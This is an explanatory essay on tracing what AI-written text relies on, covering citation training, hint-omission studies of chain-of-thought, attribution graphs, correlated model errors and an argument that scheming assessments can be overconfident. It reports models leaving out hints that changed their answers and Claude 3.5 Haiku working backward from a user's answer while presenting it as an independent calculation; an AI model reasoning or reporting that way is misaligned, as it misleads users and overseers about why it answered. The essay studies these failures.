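Huang and colleagues tested the approach on more realistic text, using Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. Appending a title to each document, or repeating it more often, was no longer enough, so they developed *active indexing*, which adds artificial training examples. Some are questions about what a named document contains, and others combine facts from several documents and cite each by title. The table gives the percentage of correct citations for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and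 for GPT-4.1, which received three examples but no special training.

| Source of the answers | Title appended (%) | Active indexing (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| New fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not reported |

GPT-4.1's answers about the scientific papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations were right. Comparing it with the Qwen model is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the software allowed Qwen to produce only titles that existed in the collection.

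For the Wikipedia and web questions, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the claim elsewhere. The fictional documents are a better test of whether the model cites the source it learned from, since it could hardly have learned their contents anywhere else. About three-quarters of its citations were wrong on that test.

Models also identify a document from its full text more reliably than they identify the source of their own answers. When Huang and colleagues repeated the fictional documents without artificial examples, the model could name a document from its full text 74.6% of the time. Given only a question and its own answer, it named the right document 6.0% of the time. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

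The main obstacle to using this method in pretraining is the amount of extra text it needs. Huang and colleagues added 2.75 billion tokens of artificial examples to a collection of 390 million tokens, a ratio of about seven to one, and citations were still improving when they tried sixteen to one. At seven to one, the 5.9 trillion tokens of general text used for Olmo 3 would need more than 40 trillion tokens of examples. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. That would require fewer examples, but the model might then cite Wikipedia for something it had learned from another source.

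### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might show what an argument actually relies on, including grounds that the finished text omits. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biasing cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

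Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

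Those models date from early 2025. Young reported in 2026 that reasoning models acknowledge misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss some of these acknowledgments.

*Did the Model Use That?* tests whether training the reasoning solves the problem. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to state in its reasoning when a user's suggestion was influencing its answer. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: how often the model acknowledges information that mattered, and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model that always acknowledges a suggestion, never does, or guesses scores 0.50. After training, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final answer stayed at 0.50. The model acknowledged the suggestion in its reasoning but still wrote "none" when asked at the end what it had relied on.

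The clerk's request may contain a hint too. If the clerk asked for reasons to lower the speed limit, the model may have recommended 30 km/h because of that wording, and then reasoned about pedestrians. If the reasoning doesn't mention the request, that is weak evidence that the wording didn't matter. A better test would be to ask for the memo again in neutral words.

### Training a model to report what changed its answer

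*Did the Model Use That?* turns that test into a training method. Each prompt contains a question and a piece of outside information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. The experimenters record the model's answer, then remove the information and sample four new answers. The information counts as influential if the original answer agrees with it and at most one of the new answers does. It counts as non-influential if the original answer disagrees with it or at least three of the new answers agree with it. The experimenters discard the remaining cases.

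Suppose the clerk writes "I think 30 km/h is right, but I'm not sure", and the model recommends 30. The model also writes four memos without seeing that remark. If none of them recommends 30, the remark influenced the recommendation. If all four do, the clerk can learn something from the model's agreement, because the remark did not produce it.

Four samples give only a rough label when the model is undecided. If the model would recommend 30 half the time without the remark, the test labels the remark influential in 5 of 16 cases and non-influential in another 5, and gives no label in the remaining 6. The method is more reliable when the model nearly always gives the same answer without the hint.

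The experimenters first tested existing models on 1,708 questions that included a user's suggestion. They asked each model to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". The suggestions swayed each commercial model in only 126 to 396 cases. The table shows how often some of the models named the suggestion, and includes one open model before and after the training described below.

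| Model | Named the suggestion when it mattered (%) | Named it when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68 | 10 |

Most commercial models, like Claude Opus 5.5, did not mention the suggestion even when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often mentioned the suggestion when it had changed the answer, but did so almost as often when it had not, so users could learn little from the mention.

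The training method, called CREDIT, keeps the reasoning and answer in the model's own responses but replaces the last line. If the information influenced the answer, the new line names the source and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line is "none". The model then trains on the edited responses. The labels come from rerunning the model, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

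On a separate test set, balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B. Two smaller DeepSeek models improved from about 0.6 to 0.87 and 0.85. When the experimenters assigned the new lines to the wrong examples, accuracy stayed at 0.50, so learning the format alone was not enough to improve accuracy.

These scores need a baseline, because a user can often guess whether the model relied on the suggestion. Guessing that it did whenever its answer matched the suggestion scored between 0.76 and 0.89. It is harder to tell when the model agrees with the suggestion but might have given the same answer anyway. In these cases, the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 before training. The gain is smaller here, but it gives users information they did not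 already have.

The skill transferred only partly to kinds of information not seen in training. After Qwen3-8B trained on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for labels attached to the question but hardly changed for notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). When it trained on suggestions alone, its accuracy at reporting tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

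The three main models also had difficulty with prompts containing two conflicting pieces of information, scoring between 0.75 and 0.79 after the standard training. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8% or 9% of the time. This matters for a memo, which may draw on a dozen fetched pages as well as the clerk's request.

A "none" from a trained model means that removing the information would probably have left the answer the same, though the model may still have used it. The results also don't show that the model can observe its own computation, since it might have learned which questions it tends to get wrong unaided and predicted from this when a suggestion would sway it. A good prediction may be enough for a user who wants to know whether the model's agreement adds anything.

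The method covers information in the prompt and questions with one short answer. For a memo, an experimenter would first have to define what counts as the same answer, perhaps one that recommends the same limit. Extending the method to training data would be much harder, because the method needs thousands of labels and each label would require retraining the model.

### Tracing an answer through the model

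A model's internals offer evidence that does not depend on its statements. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model computed a particular output. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model, made of *features* that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a number near 36 or a mention of Texas. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They remove weak contributions to make the graph readable, then test parts of it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

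*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives an example that resembles a bad argument. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and says they got 4 by hand. The model writes that the cosine is 0.8 and 5 times 0.8 is 4, so the answer is 4. This looks like an independent check of the user's work.

The graph shows that the model worked backward from the user's answer of 4. It combined the 4 with the multiplication by 5 that comes next to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

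A reader could check this cosine with a calculator. The equivalent in the speed-limit memo would be a claim about pedestrians that the model produced because the memo had to recommend 30 km/h. An attribution graph could in principle show that the recommendation came before the claim, even if they appear in the opposite order in the reasoning text.

Such graphs capture only part of what a model does. The Anthropic researchers report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the features reproduce the original activations imperfectly, and the graph leaves out whatever they miss. It also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. The method traces one token at a time, so a 60-token memo would need many graphs, and someone would have to interpret them.

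### From the computation to the training data

An attribution graph begins with the words of the prompt and ends with the next token, so training documents do not appear in it. Suppose a graph showed that a feature for danger to children made "30" more likely in the memo. The model could have learned that feature from accident reports, parenting advice or novels, and the graph would look the same in each case.

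Hohensinner and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers can trace particular regions of a model's parameters to the data that shaped them, and note that studying this requires access to both the parameters and the sources. Influence estimates can provide part of the link by ranking the documents that strengthened a chosen component, as Chen, Luo and Pan did for induction heads, or a chosen direction, as in Concept Influence. An investigator could use a graph to find the feature that mattered to the memo, then estimate which documents strengthened it. Errors in the graph would carry over into the estimate, which has errors of its own. For most commercial models, only the developer could attempt both steps.

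## Arguments that look independent but share an origin

A councillor who cannot trace one memo can still compare it with others. Suppose the clerk sends the request about speed limits to models from ten companies, and all ten recommend 30 km/h. Agreement among ten advisers is normally better evidence than the opinion of one, but how much better depends on whether each could have made a mistake without the others making it too.

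### Counting memos and counting sources

A piece of evidence doubles the odds of a claim if it is twice as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. Suppose the councillor starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that the lower limit would reduce injuries in her town, and that each memo alone would double those odds. If the ten memos are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds become 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

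If all ten models are repeating one report, the first memo doubles the odds to 1 to 2 (33%) and the other nine add nothing, since those models would have repeated the report whether or not it was right. If the memos rest on three independent reports, the odds rise by a factor of 8, to 2 to 1 (67%). The councillor sees the same ten memos in both cases, perhaps each worded differently.

Most real cases lie somewhere between independence and copying. A formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes from Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) converts *n* correlated items into an equivalent number of independent ones:

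effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two items. It is 0 if an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other, and 1 if they are always wrong together. Ten items with *ρ* = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent items (10/5.5). Adding more items hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

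*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the number of independent votes, *m*, whose average has the same variance as the average of *n* correlated votes. If each vote has variance *v* and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* votes has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting these equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The derivation requires every vote to have the same error rate and every pair to have the same correlation.

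The effective number describes how much an average varies, so it doesn't always show how far agreement should move a reader. The same *ρ* can arise in different ways. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's tendency to err as a mixture of one factor common to all the models and noise of its own. If ten matching measurements have bell-curve errors of this kind, and each alone would double the odds, together they multiply the odds by 2^1.8, or about 3.5.

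Now suppose instead that the models all copy one source half the time and all vote independently the other half. Each says yes with probability ⅔ if the claim is true and ⅓ if it is false, so a single yes doubles the odds that the claim is true. The correlation is again 0.5. Ten yes votes multiply the odds by only 2.05, because copying is by far the most likely explanation for unanimity. A split of seven yes votes to three no votes is much stronger evidence for the claim, because it rules out copying and multiplies the odds by 16.

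### How often models make the same argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' arguments overlap, using questions people had already debated in print. *Room for Debate*, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, provided 195 debates with 1,039 short essays (median 352 words). Forums in the magazine *Boston Review* provided 61 debates with 448 longer essays (median 1,150 words). The researchers left out debates whose answers change quickly, since the models might know about later events.

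GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, without web search. Some prompts contained only the question, some asked for a varied set of essays, and some described a human author's position for the model to argue.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and supporting arguments from each essay, compared them in pairs, and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of main arguments. They agreed with each other on whether the arguments matched for 90% of the pairs, and the model's labels agreed with each researcher's judgments for 93%.

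An argument was *unique* if it matched no other argument from the same group, human or model, in the same debate. A larger group has more chances of a match, so the researchers adjusted for group size. The table gives the percentage of unique arguments when the models saw only the question.

| Arguments compared | Human authors (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3 | 3.4 |
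| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0 | 9.1 |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6 | 18.4 |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2 | 16.3 |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping the habits that prevent disease and giving up the rest. Two of the nine human authors made the same argument, while others wrote about advertising, religious purification or the need for better hand-washing. Across the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched one that a person had made.

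The 3.4% figure is based on one representative main argument per model, so it may leave out unusual arguments that a model made only occasionally. The New York Times figures for supporting arguments cover just 16 debates, in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. Even in those debates, people supported the shared argument in more varied ways than the models did. They more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models relied on general principles and unnamed research. One Claude essay used "Research indicates that" the way the speed-limit memo uses "Research shows".

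The models' essays also had a more fixed structure. They tended to open with a claim, support it and end with a proposal, as the memo does. In the New York Times debates, 29.4% of the models' supporting paragraphs led directly to a proposal, compared with 12.3% of those written by people. People more often followed one supporting paragraph with another (50.5% against 36.0%). These percentages are rough, because the labelling model assigned exactly the right roles to only about half of the paragraphs in a test, and two people agreed only slightly more often.

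Older models also resembled each other. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) studied replies to 13,498 posts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. It scored replies from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral on features such as soundness and respect. The scores of two models' replies to the same post had an average correlation of 0.51, much higher than the correlation between a model's reply and a person's.

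### Asking for variety

A user who notices the repetition can ask for different arguments. Kim and colleagues asked each model to write one essay for every human author in the debate, and to vary the claims and reasons as widely as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT-5.5 and 82% for Gemini, which was higher than the human figure.

But many of these arguments were not ones people had made. A single model typically recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments in a debate, and all five together recovered 73.9%. Together, the models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. If only one resident of the clerk's town knows that drivers would avoid a slow main street by cutting past a nursery, ten models may well miss that argument.

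Giving a model a person's main argument, background and tone affected the supporting arguments less. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, on average 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, still less than half the human figure.

### What causes the convergence

Part of the gap between people and models may come from how editors chose the human writers. The New York Times invited its contributors and *Boston Review* commissioned its replies, both presumably looking for people who would disagree. Ten traffic engineers picked at random might repeat each other more than these writers did. The comparison is a good guide to what readers would lose if models replaced the contributors to such a series, but it probably exaggerates how varied human arguments are in general.

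The models may converge because they learned from much the same text. Kim and colleagues tested a narrow version of this explanation, that the models had memorised the original debates, using six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026. Of the human main arguments, 84.0% were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but only one appeared after GPT-5.5's and one after Claude's, and the other two developers don't publish the date. The result makes it unlikely that memorised debates explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show whether the models learned from the same older text about these subjects.

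Another possible cause is post-training that rewards similar answers. The researchers tested six automatic evaluators, including two *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score a model's answers and can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to those with unique ones. Among human essays, they preferred the common argument in 59% to 75% of debates, though the 59% result could be due to chance. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates.

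Training a model with such evaluators could therefore push it towards common arguments. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to the five models, since the researchers did not train any models with these rewards.

The common arguments may also simply be better. A language model that scored argument quality preferred them in 62% to 64% of debates, but its scores may reflect the same habits that produced the arguments. Kim and colleagues did not measure quality or factual accuracy independently, and they point out that a distinctive argument is not necessarily better.

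This explanation matters because agreement is not suspicious when each adviser has found a good argument. If ten engineers separately calculate that a bridge will hold, they agree because it will, and their agreement is strong evidence. The councillor's problem is agreement that would have occurred even if the argument were bad. *Argument Collapse* cannot measure how much of the models' agreement is like this, because questions about cleanliness or speed limits have no answer key.

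Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended creative requests, such as writing a slogan, and sampled 50 answers to each. They compared the answers' embeddings and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models. The researchers suggest shared data or training on text from other models as possible explanations, but they leave the cause open.

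Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such figures are hard to interpret. The original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs already exceeded the study's main threshold of 0.8.

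This objection doesn't explain all of the convergence, since pairs in the original study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. When the critics tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. But the critics also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Neither study collected human answers for comparison. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.

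### Agreement on wrong answers

Researchers can measure shared errors directly when questions have an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

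Newer tests on narrower subjects have found even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models also share errors when they have no options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 models on numerical estimates, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions are given less weight.

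The next table shows such correlations as effective numbers. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses to a request was better. Their first panel had five small open models, each with two prompts.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
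|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of Kohli's 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

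Models could also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimated each question's difficulty from how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and a panel of independent models, or 13.5% with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with the small open models instead, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between the stronger ones. Neither measure would detect questions that are hard only for strong models.

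Errors in the answer key can also look like shared mistakes. Changing up to 10% of the key at random raised the correlation in the ten-judge panel only from 0.21 to 0.23. In Kohli's test, though, the "correct" answer is whatever most annotators chose. Where annotators disagreed, the models may share a defensible reading rather than an error.

These studies don't identify the cause of the shared errors either, but Kohli's test suggests that it is mostly something the companies have in common. The correlations were about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. If each company's own post-training were mainly responsible, the gap should be much larger.

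Hossain and colleagues tested preference training more directly by training three small models with reinforcement learning for 100 steps. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. We can infer little from such a short run about a commercial model's post-training. Separating the possible causes would require varying the pretraining text and the post-training independently, as in the four-way comparison for the memo's trial period.

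### What pooling still adds

The measured correlations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, well short of 1, so asking several models is still useful. In Kohli's panel, the average model was right 67.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The panel was right on 90.9% of the questions it answered unanimously and 63.1% of the others, so a user who checked further when the models disagreed would catch many of the errors.

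Kohli emphasises that the best single model did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others, where it scored 84.2% against 77.7% and 91.2% against 88.7%. Similarly, in the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. These results are a good reason not to rely on majorities, but they give limited help to a user who has no answer key and so cannot tell which model is best.

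Choosing models that fail differently helps more than adding similar ones. In the last two rows of the table, adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the effective number and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate models reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.4, so a panel can become more independent and still be less accurate than a few good models.

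A low average correlation across a whole panel can hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that judges with a strong bias towards the first or second position were often wrong together. The average correlation between all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions had become less reliable.

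Pooling arguments also differs from pooling votes. If the councillor can assess a reason for herself, repeating it adds nothing, but a new reason may change her mind wherever it came from. Five models asked for variety recovered almost three-quarters of the human arguments, while a single model recovered about half. She gains most from collecting memos if she lists the distinct reasons and judges each one once. For claims she has to take on trust, such as the effect of speed on injuries, she still needs to know whether the memos draw on separate studies.

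### When sound papers support a false conclusion

The same problem arises when AI systems do research and someone has to combine the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Each generation of agents helps to assess the next, and the final product is an estimated probability that the new model is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective).

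The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work and each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the new model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how such models behave, so if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

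Suppose an assessor begins with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that it is not. If the assessor treats the ten papers as independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading them all, the assessor still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is false. If it is false, the papers are no evidence either way, and the chance of scheming remains 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 5%.

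Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to three sources:

- **The agents**, which may share parameters, training data and the biases of the reward model they trained with.
- **The human reviewers**, who may share biases and so miss the same mistakes.
- **The research process**, in which different papers use the same assumptions, methods and concepts.

The agents' papers are expected to be more correlated than human research, partly because many agents may be copies of one model. Measurements of simpler tasks support this. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as a panel of nine models. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable,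 and sorting sentences is very different from designing experiments.

Pairwise correlations may not reveal a dependency. Suppose each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong, but the number of wrong papers is always zero or two. Learning that one paper is wrong gives no information about either of the others, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number of independent papers is 3. Yet anyone who knows whether two of the papers are wrong can work out whether the third is. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once.

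In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because developers might discover that an assessment was overconfident only after deploying a dangerous model. They discuss several remedies but have not tested any of them on this problem.

One way to make a shared origin visible is to map the dependencies in a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram whose links show how the probability of one statement depends on others. Specialists in safety assessment have already proposed such networks. For the ten papers, the shared theory would be a single statement linked to all of them, so doubting it would lower confidence in every result. The method works only if someone notices the shared assumption and adds it to the diagram.

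Another proposal reduces the number of papers to combine. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could check the smaller set more carefully. But the new studies would be scored on how well these predictions match the original conclusions, so if every original paper had made the same mistake, new studies that repeated it would score well.

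The researchers also call for new methods of *scalable oversight*, in which people supervise difficult work by breaking it into parts they can judge. Combining the parts is easy if they are steps in a deduction, because the conclusion follows if every step holds. It is much harder if the parts are probabilities that depend on one another.

Finally, they suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events, which would directly measure how well the agents combine related evidence. This test needs events with known outcomes. An agent that did well might still miss an assumption shared by ten papers on scheming, a topic where the outcome would be known only after deployment.

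## Showing dependence to readers and reviewers

The clerk, the councillor and the road-safety institute might all ask what the speed-limit memo depends on, but they need different answers. The clerk wants to avoid presenting someone else's work as the town's own. The councillor wants to know whether to believe the memo. The institute may want credit for its report, or payment.

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue that no single form of attribution can satisfy everyone with a stake in training data. They distinguish creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers, whose interests often conflict. In fact-checking, for example, creators may want a system to quote the passage it cites, while readers may prefer a simple answer. They therefore propose that the parties settle, for each use of a model,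 who has a stake, what attribution should achieve, and how it should work in practice.

The parties must first agree on what to attribute. A newsworthy claim needs a source, but a sentence like "grass is green" does not. A programmer may care about a borrowed algorithm, a scientist about a claim and a novelist about style. The parties must then agree on what links an output to a source, which could be a match, evidence of influence, or simply the developer's use of the document. Since hundreds of documents may qualify, the parties need a rule for which ones to show first. Wührl and colleagues suggest favouring rare content over common phrases and older documents over newer ones, so that nobody gains credit by copying a page.

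That order is fair to creators but would often serve the councillor badly. The oldest document to state that lower speeds save lives could be a leaflet published decades before the best studies. She needs support for the memo's second sentence, so the strongest study should come first, whoever wrote it. She needs the warrant for the first sentence, which no ranking of documents will provide. Wührl and colleagues have not tested their rules on readers.

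### How source displays affect readers

Commercial systems mostly show their sources as links or small icons. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays on 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and one gave five times the correct starting dose. Depending on the group, the screenshot also showed source icons, a confidence rating, icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or nothing extra.

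Participants hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Source icons and plain confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages did, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a detectable difference.

Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment measures how a display affects readers who don't check them. In a survey by the same researchers, only 14 of 1,000 chatbot users said they always verify answers. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which sources made people more confident, while checking the sources helped them judge when to rely on the system.

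Highlighting has mixed effects too. In one study they cite, colour-coding parts of an answer by factuality made the answer easier to check. In another, highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

A more detailed display can make readers trust a model less without changing what they do with its text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations, but they kept about the same amount of the AI's wording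 in both cases. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

That study measured reliance by counting changed words, so deleting one false claim counted for less than rephrasing a whole paragraph. Some participants may have made better edits without making more of them. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) assessed the quality of edits directly. Its interface lets readers expand a citation to see an excerpt, then expand the excerpt's own citations to see the evidence behind it. In a lab study, participants revised AI-written claims substantially better with this interface than with a chat interface for papers, with about the same effort.

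The second expansion takes the reader closer to whoever collected the data, which addresses Hardwig's point that most footnotes are themselves appeals to authority. All of these displays help readers see what supports a sentence, but none explains why the model wrote it. Van Dort and Heuss note that a correct citation may still be unfaithful, and that the promise of verification matters most to people who lack the expertise to assess the documents.

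### Mapping claims and premises

An *argument map* is a diagram with each statement in a box and arrows from reasons to the claims they support. Anyone can draw one by hand for the three-sentence memo. Researchers have tried to automate the mapping of long documents, with moderate accuracy.

PaperTrail extracts claims with a language model, using a prompt based partly on Toulmin's scheme. On BioClaimDetect, a collection of texts in which people had marked the claims, the software found 88% of the marked claims, and 63% of the claims it extracted matched a marked one. Its *F1 score*, a kind of average of the two rates, was 0.73. On a collection whose reference claims came from another model, the score was 0.65. Martin-Boyle and colleagues inspected the extra claims and judged most of them valid, since the software often splits one marked claim into several.

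Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, go further and extract the links between statements. Their software records which results a paper uses to support each conclusion, and which conclusions it uses to support each main finding. Three researchers checked 139 of the extracted statements against the papers and judged 77% of them factually accurate. In 12% of the cases, the software cited the wrong passage as evidence.

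Neither test measures whether software can find a warrant. An arrow from "fewer injuries" to "lower the limit" shows that the memo offers the first as a reason for the second, but not what assumption connects them. Accuracy is also hard to define for warrants, because several fit the memo equally well. Two annotators could write different ones without either misreading the text.

A map could list several possible warrants for the councillor to accept or reject. She could then test each one on other cases, such as a limit of 10 km/h. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an educational study in which recomposing arguments with Toulmin's elements improved critical thinking, so rewriting the memo to include its warrants may be worthwhile even if no software can do it for her.

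### What reviewers notice

Scientific papers are convenient for testing reviewers because a researcher can plant errors and count how many each reviewer finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the weakest found 30. Combined, the systems found 93.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted statements that the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Reviewers would have the same difficulty noticing the omission in the memo that lists six successful towns and leaves out the other fourteen.

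A missing warrant is probably even harder to notice. Psychologists have conventions about what a paper should disclose, so a reviewer can use a checklist. Few people expect a memo to state its warrants, and a reviewer who shares the priorities a memo relies on may not notice when one is missing.

Pooling helped because different systems found different errors, whereas running the same model three times found nothing new. It also produced a lot to read, since the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were wrong.

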